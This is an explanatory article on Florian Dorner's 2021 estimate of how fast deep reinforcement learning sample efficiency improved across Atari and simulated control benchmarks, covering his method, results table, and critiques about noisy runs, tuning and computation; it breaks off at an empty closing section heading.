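# Dorner's estimate of how fast deep reinforcement learning has improved in sample efficiency

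## Sample efficiency and why Dorner set out to measure it

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learning program needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers discuss it most in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which neural networks learn by trial and error and may need years' worth of play to master a video game. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Florian Dorner (2021) estimated that the experience required to reach a fixed score in video games and simulated robot control had halved every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task.

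### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, *s′*, and returns a number, the reward *r*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. The agent has to find good actions by trial and error because nobody shows it the right ones, and the reward for a good action may come hundreds of steps later.

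A sample is one such step, recorded as (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*). For Atari games, Dorner counts samples in game frames, although agents commonly repeat each action for four frames.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, use the Atari game Breakout as their example. The player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. For the agent, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick position and the reward is the change in score. Unlike a human player, the agent starts without knowing how balls bounce off walls. With enough play, their agent at Google DeepMind learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind.

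That agent was DQN, short for deep Q-network, and most of the Atari work that Dorner examined descends from it. "Deep" refers to its neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable numbers. Older methods could keep a table with an entry for every state, or rely on screen features that a programmer had picked out. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, which allows far too many possible pictures for a table. A network can take in the raw pixels and learn to treat similar screens alike, but this takes many small adjustments, which use up samples.

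Researchers usually report the result as a training curve, a plot of the agent's score against the number of samples it has used. The curve tends to start near the score of random play, climb, and flatten out. Dorner's data come from such curves.

### Cheap frames and expensive ones

How much the sample count matters depends on where the samples come from. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running Atari games as learning problems, runs at 60 frames per second at normal playing speed. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a single copy can emulate up to 6,000 frames per second. A laboratory can also run many copies at once.

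Researchers made heavy use of simulated experience. In 2015, DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 38.6 days of continuous play (Dorner's text mistakenly says "hours"). Within about five years, the most ambitious projects had reached 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years. Training time fell even so. DQN took 9.5 days to train, while MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours. Dorner notes that a billion frames on another simulator cost about 25 dollars. Generating simulated experience has since become even faster. In *Deep RL and the future of AI*, Cashin-Garbutt (2025) quotes the machine learning professor Jakob Foerster as saying that academic laboratories can now run experiments around 1,000 times faster than before.

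Experience is harder to collect with physical robots. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) notes that robots wear out, break, damage other things, and need repairs and fresh batteries. They also cannot run faster than real time, so the only way to collect more experience per hour is to buy more robots, which also need maintenance. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) extend the point to data centres, recommender systems and other machinery for which a good simulator rarely exists. Often there is only one copy of the system, and a single time step may last from an hour to several months. The agent's mistakes while it explores also have real consequences.

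Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, give an unusually direct comparison, because they moved the Atari games themselves into the physical world. Their robot watches a screen through a camera and pushes an actual joystick. In early builds the screws worked loose, the plastic gears in the motors wore out, a plastic connecting part broke, and then the joystick wore out as well. Once they had fixed all this, the agent learned on each of six games in five and a half hours per run. DQN's 200 million frames would have taken the same robot 38.6 days per game, about 170 times as long. (Javed and colleagues report average reward, not the usual Atari scores, so their result says little about how their agent's skill compares with DQN's.)

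In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tabulated how much training recent robot-arm systems used for each task. Robot time ranged from 20 minutes for inserting a circuit board to 31.5 hours for an orange-juicing task. Developers who counted individual steps reported between 28,000 and 36,000. All the earlier systems in the table began with human demonstrations, and the fastest of them practised from a narrow range of starting positions. QT-Opt, an older grasping system, had needed months of robot time across a fleet. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) reports that Smith and colleagues got a four-legged robot to walk forward after 20 minutes of practice on the hardware. Learning on real robots is therefore feasible today, with very little data by the standards of simulated Atari.

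A record Atari score that took billions of frames may therefore mean very little for a robot, and this worry motivates Dorner's paper. He argues that progress on simulated benchmarks may not carry over to real applications unless agents come to need fewer samples or simulators become good enough for training to transfer. Better simulators are a serious alternative that many roboticists pursue, but transfer is difficult. When Javed and colleagues moved trained policies from one joystick robot to another of identical design, performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. A simulator will usually differ from the real machine by more than those two robots differed from each other.

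Dorner wrote the paper as a preprint at ETH Zurich's Institute of Science, Technology and Policy, and did part of the work as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It was intended for people who study the future of employment, the malicious use of AI and its larger effects on society, some of whom also forecast AI progress. Some benchmark papers had compared a new method's sample use with that of one or two predecessors, but Dorner knew of no systematic study of the trend in sample efficiency.

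### The three test beds

The first test bed consists of 57 Atari games, which the agent learns from the pixels on the screen. The set grew in stages, from 7 games in DeepMind's first DQN paper of 2013 to 49 in 2015, and another group at DeepMind soon added eight more. Points in one game bear no relation to points in another, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

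The human baseline is a professional games tester with about two hours of practice at the game. If random play earns 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's normalized score is 50%. Scores can exceed 100%, and human world records have a median normalized score of 4,400%.

Dorner takes the median of these scores over the 57 games because researchers had published training curves for the median more often than for other measures, and because a few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean. But the median is the 29th of the 57 ranked scores, so an agent can fail completely at the 28 hardest games without lowering its median.

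The second test bed is a set of five locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The agent controls the joints of a simulated body and earns reward mainly for moving it forward. Walker2D is a humanoid without arms, Humanoid has arms, HalfCheetah is a two-legged "cheetah", Hopper has one leg and Ant has four. The agent receives state data from the simulator, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. Each task has its own scoring scale and researchers seldom normalize the scores, so Dorner treats each task separately.

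The third group consists of four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They also run on MuJoCo, but the agent has to learn from pixels. This is harder than learning from state data, because the agent must first work out from the image where everything is. In Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the agent controls bodies much like those in Walker2D and HalfCheetah. In Finger Spin, a finger has to rotate a hinged object, and Ball in Cup Catch resembles the children's toy with a ball on a string. Scores range from 0 to 1,000.

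Dorner chose these tasks mainly because they were popular. Many groups had used them and had settled on rough conventions for testing and reporting, which made published results easier to compare. The tasks' popularity also made them somewhat representative of the field. Dorner's other reason was their intermediate difficulty, which allows a wide range of partial success. Few algorithms would reach any given score on a very hard task, and a very easy one would leave no room for improvement.

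Dorner concedes that this choice may tilt the sample towards fast-moving problems, because tasks probably stay popular when people keep making progress on them. The sample also contains no physical robots, which is odd for a study motivated by real-world use. Robot benchmarks existed, but hardly anyone had reported results on them. The most cited of the three that Dorner lists had 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers contained a result on the benchmark.

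### What 1/S means

Dorner defines sample efficiency for a particular task, score and algorithm together:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / S

where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task. If one algorithm needs 50 million frames to reach a given score and another needs 25 million, the second is twice as efficient. The idea comes from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who had proposed judging a method by the smallest amount of data with which its performance exceeds a chosen minimum.

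Dorner draws a horizontal line at a chosen score on a plot of training curves and reads off how many samples each algorithm needed to reach it. The obvious alternative is to fix the number of samples and compare the scores, by drawing a vertical line at, say, 200 million frames and reading off each curve's height.

Scores are hard to compare because it is unclear how much progress a doubled score represents. The next hundred points may be easy to gain in one game and nearly impossible in another, and even within a game they may become harder to gain as play improves. Image recognition has the same problem. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater feat than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Halving the number of samples, by contrast, means the same thing in every task, and on a robot it halves the hours of operation.

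Under this definition, an algorithm's sample efficiency depends on the score chosen. Suppose algorithm A reaches a score of 50% after 10 million frames and 100% after 150 million, while algorithm B takes 20 million and 80 million. A is twice as efficient at the lower score, and B is nearly twice as efficient at the higher one. An algorithm that never reaches the chosen score has no S and can't be compared at that score. Dorner therefore repeats the measurement at several performance thresholds.

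### Samples and computation

Dorner adapted the method from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which tracked how much less computation neural networks needed over time. Hernandez and Brown counted the arithmetic operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. By 2019, reaching that target took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of the original Moore's law would have given only a factor of 11 over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022)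 later estimated a halving time of about nine months for image recognition, with an uncertainty range (3.6 to 25 months) that includes the earlier figure.

Dorner also fixed a performance level, but counted the samples needed to reach it instead of the computation. One count can fall while the other rises. Suppose algorithm A needs 10 million samples and does one unit of computation on each, while algorithm B needs 1 million samples and does 20 units on each. B is ten times as sample-efficient but half as compute-efficient, because it uses 20 million units of computation to A's 10 million. With a fast simulator, A may well be the better choice. On a robot that yields ten samples a second, A needs more than eleven days of continuous operation and B about 28 hours, and few people would mind the extra computation.

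In Hernandez and Brown's figures, GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, matched AlexNet after 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation, so the overall saving was only 4.3-fold. They call the reduction in passes data efficiency, but it is not quite what Dorner measures. Every pass uses the same images, so a network that needs fewer passes saves computation without needing fewer images. Dorner counts each new step of interaction as one sample, even if an agent stores it and learns from it twenty times.

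OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, listed sample efficiency as a separate measure of progress in its summary of their study, and called it key when data are scarce. Hernandez and Brown got their numbers by retraining most of the image networks themselves. Dorner considered replication in deep reinforcement learning too difficult for that, and instead used training curves that other researchers had published.

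## How published training curves became doubling times

To find the curves, Dorner started with papers he already knew. He then searched Google Scholar for papers citing a benchmark, the software behind it or the first major use of deep reinforcement learning on it, and went through the 30 most relevant hits. He repeated the search for papers since 2019 and since 2020, because recent work has had less time to collect citations. Whenever a paper on his list quoted comparable results from another paper, he added that paper too, continuing until he found no new ones.

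Dorner could not use many papers on the list because they gave only final scores, which don't show when during training an agent passed a given score. For Atari, he found 13 algorithms whose median human-normalized score he could follow throughout training. He had about 20 algorithms for control from state data and 12 for control from pixels, though few of these papers covered every task.

When a curve crossed the performance threshold several times, Dorner counted the first crossing. If the plot was too coarse, he interpolated. He dropped results when the plot began above the threshold or the axis made no sense. In one paper, for example, the distance from 0 to 0.5 on the horizontal axis differed visibly from the distance from 0.5 to 1.

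Dorner dated each result by the first preprint that contained it. This matters because later papers often redraw the curves of older algorithms. Seven of the 13 Atari curves, including DQN's, come from the 2017 paper on Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, but Dorner dated each of them by the algorithm's original paper. He made an exception for a retuned version of DDPG, an early control algorithm, which was the first method on his list to score 6,000 on HalfCheetah. He dated it by the paper that reported the retuning.

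### Three ways to fit a line

The result is a set of points, each with a date and a number of samples. Many lie above earlier points, since a new algorithm may be designed for a higher final score and need more samples than its predecessors to reach a modest one. Dorner wanted the trend in the best available method, so he replaced each point's sample count with the lowest count achieved up to that date. This record series starts with the first algorithm that reached the threshold.

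Suppose four papers appear at months 0, 12, 24 and 36, and their algorithms need 200, 100, 150 and 25 million frames. The third result is not a record, so the record series is 200, 100, 100, 25.

If sample efficiency grows exponentially, the logarithm of the record falls along a straight line:

log₂ S(t) = a − t/T

Here S(t) is the number of samples needed at time t, a is the logarithm of the number needed at time zero, and T is the doubling time. Each time t increases by T, the logarithm falls by one and the number of samples needed halves. In the example, the logarithms of the record (in millions of frames) are 7.64, 6.64, 6.64 and 4.64. The best-fitting line through these four points falls by 0.075 a month, so T is 1/0.075, or about 13.3 months.

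One could also fit only the results that broke the record, which were 200 at month 0, 100 at month 12 and 25 at month 36. These lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 12 months. This estimate is shorter because the fit leaves out the paper that made no progress.

Dorner preferred to fit all the points because this accounts for periods of stagnation and reduces the effect of a single outlier. However, it also means that papers which broke no record still influence the estimate through their dates. If a fifth paper appears at month 48 with an algorithm that needs 40 million frames, the record stays at 25 million, but the fit now includes another flat stretch and the doubling time rises from 13.3 to 15 months. Dorner notes that his search may have found recent papers of this kind more easily than old ones.

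His third method uses a paper's date only if the paper set a new record. It treats the record as a step function in continuous time (200 million frames until month 12, 100 million until month 36 and 25 million from then on) and fits the line to the whole function. The doubling time therefore depends on where one chooses to end the function. With least squares, stopping at month 48 gives about 14 months and stopping at month 72 gives about 19, although the record didn't change in between. An early result also gains weight for every month it remains unbeaten, however weak it was.

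### The estimates

The table gives the doubling times from Dorner's preferred fit. For Atari, the thresholds are the median scores of DQN and three successors from 2015 to 2017 (Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51). For each control task, they are scores in that task's own points.

| Task | Input | Doubling time in months, by threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | pixels | DQN: 10.8; Double DQN: 9.9; Dueling DQN: 15.4; C51: 17.8 |
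| Walker2D | state | 1,000: 14.6; 3,000: 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | state | 2,000: 8.8; 6,000: 7.3 |
| Humanoid | state | 2,000: 6.5; 6,000: 4.8 |
| Hopper | state | 1,000: 24; 3,000: 8 |
| Ant | state | 1,000: 16.4; 3,000: 11.6 |
| Walker Walk | pixels | 400: 4.5; 600: 3.9; 800: 3.8 |
| Cheetah Run | pixels | 400: 3.7; 600: 8.5; 800: 9.2 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | pixels | 400: 4.0; 600: 3.9; 800: 3.8 |
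| Finger Spin | pixels | 400: 4.0; 600: 4.1; 800: 4.3 |

Over four years, a doubling time of 10.8 months multiplies sample efficiency by about 22, and one of 17.8 months by about 6.5. Both doubling times are for the same games, but the first is for reaching DQN's score and the second is for reaching C51's, which is higher. The second also rests on a shorter period, because the record series for C51's score starts in 2017, two years after the one for DQN's.

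Raising the score threshold does not consistently lengthen or shorten the estimated doubling time. In all five state-based tasks, the higher score has the shorter doubling time, and for Hopper it is a third as long. On Atari, the two strongest baselines have the longest doubling times, and Cheetah Run follows the same pattern. The table is therefore not evidence that sample efficiency improves faster for easy skills or for hard ones.

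The average doubling time is 11 months for control from state data and 5 months for control from pixels. Because these are averages of doubling times, slow cases such as Hopper weigh heavily. Averaging the rates of progress instead would give about 9 months for the state-based tasks. The pixel-based estimates cover a much shorter period, because the Control Suite only appeared in 2018 and Dorner stopped collecting data in August 2020. He considers them less robust than the state-based ones and warns against extrapolating them.

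For Atari, he also held the number of frames fixed and tracked the score. With 200 million frames per game, the best median score doubled about every 23 months. With no limit on frames, it doubled about every 12 months, while the number of frames used by the most ambitious projects doubled every 7 months. Dorner concludes that about half of the progress in record scores came from using more samples. He calls the slopes "fairly uncertain" because they are based on few results, and a doubled score is hard to interpret. But the rising scores at 200 million frames confirm that agents were learning more from the same amount of play.

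### When the record hardly moves

The choice among the three fits usually matters less than the choice of task and threshold. For Walker2D at 3,000 points, the fits give doubling times of 10.9, 9.1 and 10.8 months. The estimates for Humanoid at 2,000 points vary more, with 6.5 months from all results, 4.2 from the records alone and 11.1 from the continuous-time fit.

The fits disagree most when the threshold is C51's score on Atari:

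| Fit | Doubling time at the C51 threshold |
|---|---|
| All results | 17.8 months |
| New records only | 1.2 months |
| Continuous time, ending November 2019 | 25.6 months |
| Continuous time, ending August 2020 | 42.6 months |

C51 appeared in 2017, and the measured record changed only once in the following three years. A fit to the records alone therefore uses two points, which are so close together in time that the line through them is extremely steep. The continuous-time fit includes the long period without a new record that followed, and its estimated doubling time grows by 17 months when the end date moves by nine months. Over four years, sample efficiency would increase about a trillionfold if it doubled every 1.2 months, but would only slightly more than double if it doubled every 42.6 months.

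None of these numbers can be treated as the doubling time at C51's level, because a single improvement followed by a long pause doesn't determine a rate. The 17.8 months in the main table is only a compromise between the jump and the pause. It is also the upper end of the "10 to 18 months" in the paper's abstract, so the range for Atari is less secure at the top than at the bottom. At DQN's score, where the record changed more often, the four estimates lie between 8.2 and 12.2 months.

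Even there, a steady exponential is a simplification. Dorner found hardly any improvement between Dueling DQN and C51, which appeared more than a year and a half apart. Several advances followed quickly, and the record he measured for Atari dates from 2018.

### Lucky runs

This method assumes that a published curve shows how many samples an algorithm needs, but two runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can differ widely, because the network starts from random numbers and the agent explores partly at random. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms from Dorner's control data, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO's scores on one task ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000, and on another task 30% of its runs failed.

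Half a year after Dorner's paper, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that published comparisons typically rested on 3 to 10 runs per task and often gave no indication of the uncertainty. To find out how much this mattered, they trained five algorithms 100 times each, more runs than most research groups can afford, on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with about two hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs, treating each set as a separate publication, and measured how much the median score varied between sets.

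Median scores varied enough between runs to reverse the rankings of algorithms. DER was probably better than OTR, although the published medians had suggested the opposite. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, and even then the medians from two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. These algorithms were trained on very little data, which makes results especially variable, so the medians that Dorner used, from 57 games and far longer training, may be steadier. However, the seven curves he took from the Rainbow paper show only one run per game.

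The evidence is more direct for control from pixels. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine algorithms on six Control Suite tasks, and seven of the nine are among Dorner's twelve. Most of the nine did not consistently outrank the algorithms they were supposed to improve on, and Agarwal and colleagues describe many of the reported gains as "spurious".

This kind of noise distorts a record series, because a lucky result stays in it until somebody improves on it, while an unlucky one is left out. Suppose that the last algorithm in the invented example normally needs 50 million frames, but the published run happened to need only 25 million. The doubling time based on the algorithm's normal performance would be 20 months, and the lucky run shortens it to 13.3. More results bring more chances for such luck, so the record number of frames will tend to fall even if the algorithms don't improve.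 Dorner's rule for reading the curves also lowers the frame counts, because a jittery curve touches the threshold before it settles there. He gives no confidence intervals for the doubling times to show how large these effects might be.

Lucky runs are unlikely to account for the whole trend, though. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games, for 50 million steps. Both varied a great deal, but Rainbow's 5th percentile, averaged over the games, was 49% on a normalized scale, while DQN's 95th percentile was only 28%. The pixel-based gains are larger still. A doubling time of four months gives about a 180-fold improvement over two and a half years, which is hard to attribute to lucky runs. Neighbouring records are harder to tell apart. Agarwal and colleagues found that C51, supposedly far better than DQN, overlapped heavily with a version of DQN that used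 a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers). The improvement from the first record to the last is therefore probably real, but the date of each step between them is much less certain.

### Curves that do not match

Some of the difficulty came from the papers Dorner relied on. The original paper on PlaNet, a 2018 algorithm for control from pixels, showed even a run near the bottom of the range scoring about 600 on Cheetah Run after roughly a million steps. A later paper reported an average for PlaNet that stayed below 524 for five million steps. The two results cannot describe the same experiment, so Dorner took PlaNet's curve from a third paper. In another case, he assumed that an axis was in thousands of steps, because the literal reading would have made the algorithm several orders of magnitude better than anything before it, and nobody had remarked on such an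 improvement.

Two papers on control from state data counted episodes, or attempts at the task, instead of steps. Dorner converted episodes to steps using the standard 1,000 steps per episode, which overstates the number of samples if some episodes ended early. For SLAC, a pixel-based algorithm, he wasn't sure whether the published curves included 10,000 steps of preliminary training. Adding them changed the doubling times by at most 0.3 months.

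Mixing simulator versions could matter more. Most of the state-based results come from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that packages the locomotion tasks in a common format. Gym has had several versions, and a baseline algorithm performed similarly across them on most tasks but not all. Dorner used only version 1 for results up to the end of 2018. From 2019 onwards, he included results from version 2 and from papers that didn't specify a version. Progress after 2018 would therefore look faster than it was on any task that the change made easier, and slower on any task it made harder. Measuring this effect would require running the same algorithms on both versions, because it can't be determined from the published curves.

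Dorner noticed that the Atari training curves rarely reached the final scores reported for the same algorithms, and that the gap was second largest for DQN. If DQN's curve is too low, the starting point would look worse than it was, which would exaggerate the progress since.

### Results that are missing

Omissions can also distort the trend. The estimates omit several of the strongest Atari systems because their papers contained no suitable curves. For the 2,000-point threshold on HalfCheetah, Dorner left out three algorithms, some of which may have set records, because the plots had too little resolution near zero to show when they crossed it.

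The most conspicuous gap is MuZero, which in 2019 reached a median score of 731% after 200 million frames. Dorner writes that without its curve he "might underestimate the actual doubling time", but the omission would make his estimate too long. In the invented example, adding a fifth paper at month 48 whose algorithm needs 12.5 million frames shortens the doubling time from 13.3 to 12 months. He probably meant that he might underestimate the speed of progress. He also mentions that he found no improvement on the full set of games in 2020, which has the opposite effect because it lengthens the doubling time.

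Including MuZero would shorten the estimate only if its curve had set a record, which its final score doesn't prove. LASER, another strong system of 2019, also did well at 200 million frames, but its curve rose in nearly a straight line and crossed the lower thresholds late. In *EfficientZero*, a forum discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2021) later estimated from a published chart that after two hours of play, the data-saving version of MuZero reached about 50% of human performance and a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data reached about 25%. These are rough readings for 26 relatively easy games, but they suggest that MuZero learned quickly from the start. If so, its curve would have set a new record in late 2019 and shortened the doubling times for Atari, particularly at C51's score, where the record had stopped improving.

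## What lies behind the improvement: algorithms, tuning and computing power

Published curves show that agents needed fewer samples over time, but not why. Dorner credits several improvements in algorithms. He also considers whether researchers began tuning their agents for sample efficiency, and whether they used more computation per sample.

### How algorithms save samples

Almost all the records in Dorner's data belong to off-policy algorithms, which can learn from stored experience. DQN and its successors learn a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. For each sample (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), an update moves this estimate towards

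*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions *a′*. The formula does not depend on the policy that chose *a*, so an old sample remains useful after the policy has changed. DQN stores its samples and, after every fourth decision, draws 32 of them at random for one update. It therefore uses each sample eight times on average. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from the current policy's behaviour, so they must discard samples soon after collecting them.

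The maximum in the formula introduces a bias. Suppose that four actions are each worth 10, and that the network's estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 12, and later updates pass the excess on to earlier states. The agent then wastes samples on actions that only look good. Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with a second. If the two networks' errors were independent, the second estimate would be 10 on average. (In practice the second network is an older copy of the first, so the errors are only partly independent.)

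Better exploration makes each new sample more informative. DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action, but unrelated random actions seldom lead the agent anywhere new. Noisy DQN instead adds adjustable noise to the network's weights, which changes the agent's behaviour more consistently. SAC, a control algorithm, rewards the agent for varying its actions so that it doesn't settle on the first thing that works.

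Some agents also learn a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then practise on its predictions. Small errors accumulate when the agent feeds one prediction into the next. One remedy is to keep the predicted sequences short and start them from real, stored states. Learned models contributed much to the records in simulated control. Dorner overlooks MuZero, which plans with a learned model, in writing that such models had not yet matched DQN on Atari.

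Several algorithms for control from pixels add an auxiliary objective, an extra task that teaches the network to interpret images. The reward is only one number per step, while an image contains thousands of numbers to learn from. SAC+AE, for example, compresses each frame and tries to reconstruct it. DrQ alters the same frame in different ways and trains the network to assign the altered versions similar values. Both methods let the agent learn even when it earns no reward.

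Dorner does not estimate how much each of these ideas contributed.

### An old algorithm with new settings

Simulated frames are easy to generate, so for years researchers had little reason to limit how many they used. They usually tuned their agents for the highest final score. If they later began to tune for fast learning, the number of samples needed would have fallen even without better algorithms.

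An episode from 2019 shows how large this effect can be. SimPLe, a new algorithm with a learned model, had achieved respectable Atari scores after about 100,000 decisions per game, or two hours of play, and appeared far more efficient than Rainbow. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, doubted that the learned model explained the difference. They pointed out that a store of past samples already works like a perfect model, except that the agent can consult it only about situations it has met. SimPLe had trained on 15.2 million samples generated by its model, whereas Rainbow, with its usual settings, made only one update for every four decisions.

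They therefore updated Rainbow after every decision. They also started its training sooner, calculated its targets by looking 20 steps ahead instead of 3, and used a smaller network. This version, data-efficient Rainbow (DER), matched SimPLe after 70,000 decisions. After 100,000, its median score was about 25% higher, although it had replayed only 3.2 million samples. The update frequency mattered most. Going back to one update every four decisions hurt performance more than shortening the look-ahead did, and drawing four times as many samples per update did not make up the difference.

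Kielak (2019), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, raised Rainbow's replay ratio further, from one update per four decisions to eight updates per decision, a 32-fold increase. The resulting agent, Overtrained Rainbow (OTR), beat SimPLe on 13 of 26 games and lost on the other 13. It finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak concluded that the extra updates, not the new methods, had produced the reported gains in efficiency.

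This is a convincing criticism of the comparison with SimPLe, but it doesn't show that algorithms in general contributed little. Rainbow already included a second Q-network, noisy exploration and several other improvements on DQN. Tuning made these more useful at low sample counts, and neither experiment tested how well the original DQN would have played after two hours with the same tuning.

Dorner estimates that retuning Rainbow improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, and the tuned versions came roughly two years after the original. A trend line through the two would therefore give a doubling time of about seven months, without any new algorithm. Dorner's doubling times for Atari exclude the tuned versions because they had results for only 26 of the 57 games. His separate chart of the best scores at different sample counts includes them.

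In a 2021 online discussion, Dorner posted a chart of this kind, and another participant objected that it mixed agents built for sample efficiency with agents that were not. The participant argued that the same two results would have suggested a very different trend if the data-efficient Rainbow had come out first and someone had later run Rainbow for as long as possible to set a score record. Dorner agreed that trends over time can be problematic, since researchers did not initially optimize for sample efficiency. He had left out some results because the field had switched to a smaller and easier set of games. He wrote that a separate analysis of those games might be useful, but that there had been too little variation over time when he wrote the paper, because interest in sample efficiency seemed to have picked up only in late 2019.

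The objection matters most for control from pixels, where many of the recent papers explicitly aimed at sample efficiency. Dorner suggests this may partly explain the short doubling times there. In defence of his estimates generally, he notes that the early results do not lie far above the fitted lines, whereas he would expect them to if their developers had badly neglected efficiency. But this argument only counts against a sudden change in priorities. If researchers had focused a little more on efficiency every year, the line would be steeper and the early results would still lie close to it.

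### Paying for samples with computation

More updates per sample mean more computation per sample. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange rate. They trained agents at several replay ratios σ and recorded the number of samples *D* needed to reach a fixed score. The results fit the formula

*D*(σ) = *D*min · (1 + (β/σ)^α)

where *D*min is the number of samples the agent would still need with unlimited updates, and α and β describe how quickly extra updates bring it down to that level. For SAC on four of the five state-based tasks that Dorner used, β is 4.02 and α is 0.69. With one update per sample, the agent needs 3.6 times *D*min, and with eight it needs 1.6 times *D*min. Eight times as many updates per sample thus cut the samples needed by a factor of 2.2. Total computation rises only 1.8-fold, because the agent processes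 fewer samples and works best with smaller batches. The exchange is worse on the DeepMind Control Suite, where Rybkin and colleagues used a newer algorithm with a larger network. There the same change saves 28% of the samples and costs 2.2 times the computation.

According to the formula, heavier replay can also explain only part of Dorner's trend. Even with unlimited updates, SAC would need at least *D*min samples, 3.6 times fewer than with one update per sample. Dorner's average doubling time for state-based control, 11 months, gives a 20-fold improvement over four years, so the rest would have to come from other changes. However, *D*min is extrapolated from a handful of replay ratios and may be lower for a different algorithm.

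Too many updates can make an agent worse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the stored samples then come from policies too different from the current one, and the network may also overfit to them or become less able to learn from later ones. A larger network can help. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation. Agents needed 26% more samples on average when the extra computation went only to more updates than when it was divided between updates and network size, and 11% more when it went only to network size.

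When samples are easy to collect, it makes sense to use more of them in exchange for faster training. *FlashSAC* (2026), which presents an algorithm for simulated robot control, reports that making fewer updates per sample, together with using larger networks and batches, made agents learn faster in wall-clock time. An agent tuned this way would look inefficient in Dorner's data even though it had met its developers' goal.

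Dorner doubts that computation accounts for most of the trend on Atari. The versions of DQN that dominate his comparison all had networks of the same size, and most improvements added far less computation per sample than Kielak's 32-fold increase. But he did not add up the computation behind each result, so he can't say how much more computation contributed to the trend.

### Few samples and many

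The most efficient algorithm for a long training run may be a poor choice for a short one, whether or not it is tuned. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers have often ignored this. They assumed that the best algorithms at 200 million frames would also be the strongest at 100,000 decisions, and so compared new methods with the wrong baselines.

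Korkmaz's theoretical argument concerns regret, the total reward that an agent loses while learning because it does not yet act optimally. For a simplified class of agents with linear value functions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, regret after *K* attempts at a task grows like

*d*√*K* + √*d* · *I* · *K*

where *d* is the number of adjustable features and *I* is the error that remains because the features cannot represent the values exactly. More features raise the first term, since the agent has more to learn, but they can reduce *I*. Take a small model with *d* = 10 and *I* = 0.1, and a large one with *d* = 100 and *I* = 0.001. After 10,000 attempts, the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million, it gives 326,000 and 110,000, so the large model is now well ahead.

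Korkmaz also tested agents on the 26 games of Atari 100k. Dueling DQN, from 2016, reached a median of 23% of human performance. C51 reached 9% and IQN 5%, though both are newer and do better in long training runs. Both algorithms estimate a distribution of possible future rewards instead of an average, and Korkmaz argues that a distribution takes more samples to learn. DrQ's developers had reported a score 82% above DER's, but DrQ's lead over Dueling DQN, the algorithm it builds on, was only 11%.

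The experiment is less decisive than the theory. C51 had a higher mean score than Dueling DQN, at 31% against 29%. Korkmaz also gave every algorithm the settings from the DrQ paper, which may have favoured Dueling DQN because DrQ uses the same architecture. Still, the original DQN scored a median of only 5% with those settings, so the choice of algorithm mattered even with the same tuning.

The trend Dorner measured over tens of millions of frames may therefore not hold for a robot that can collect only tens of thousands of samples. Atari 100k is closer to that situation, but Korkmaz also objects to its choice of games. SimPLe's developers selected games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow had done well.

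### Did half the progress come from more samples?

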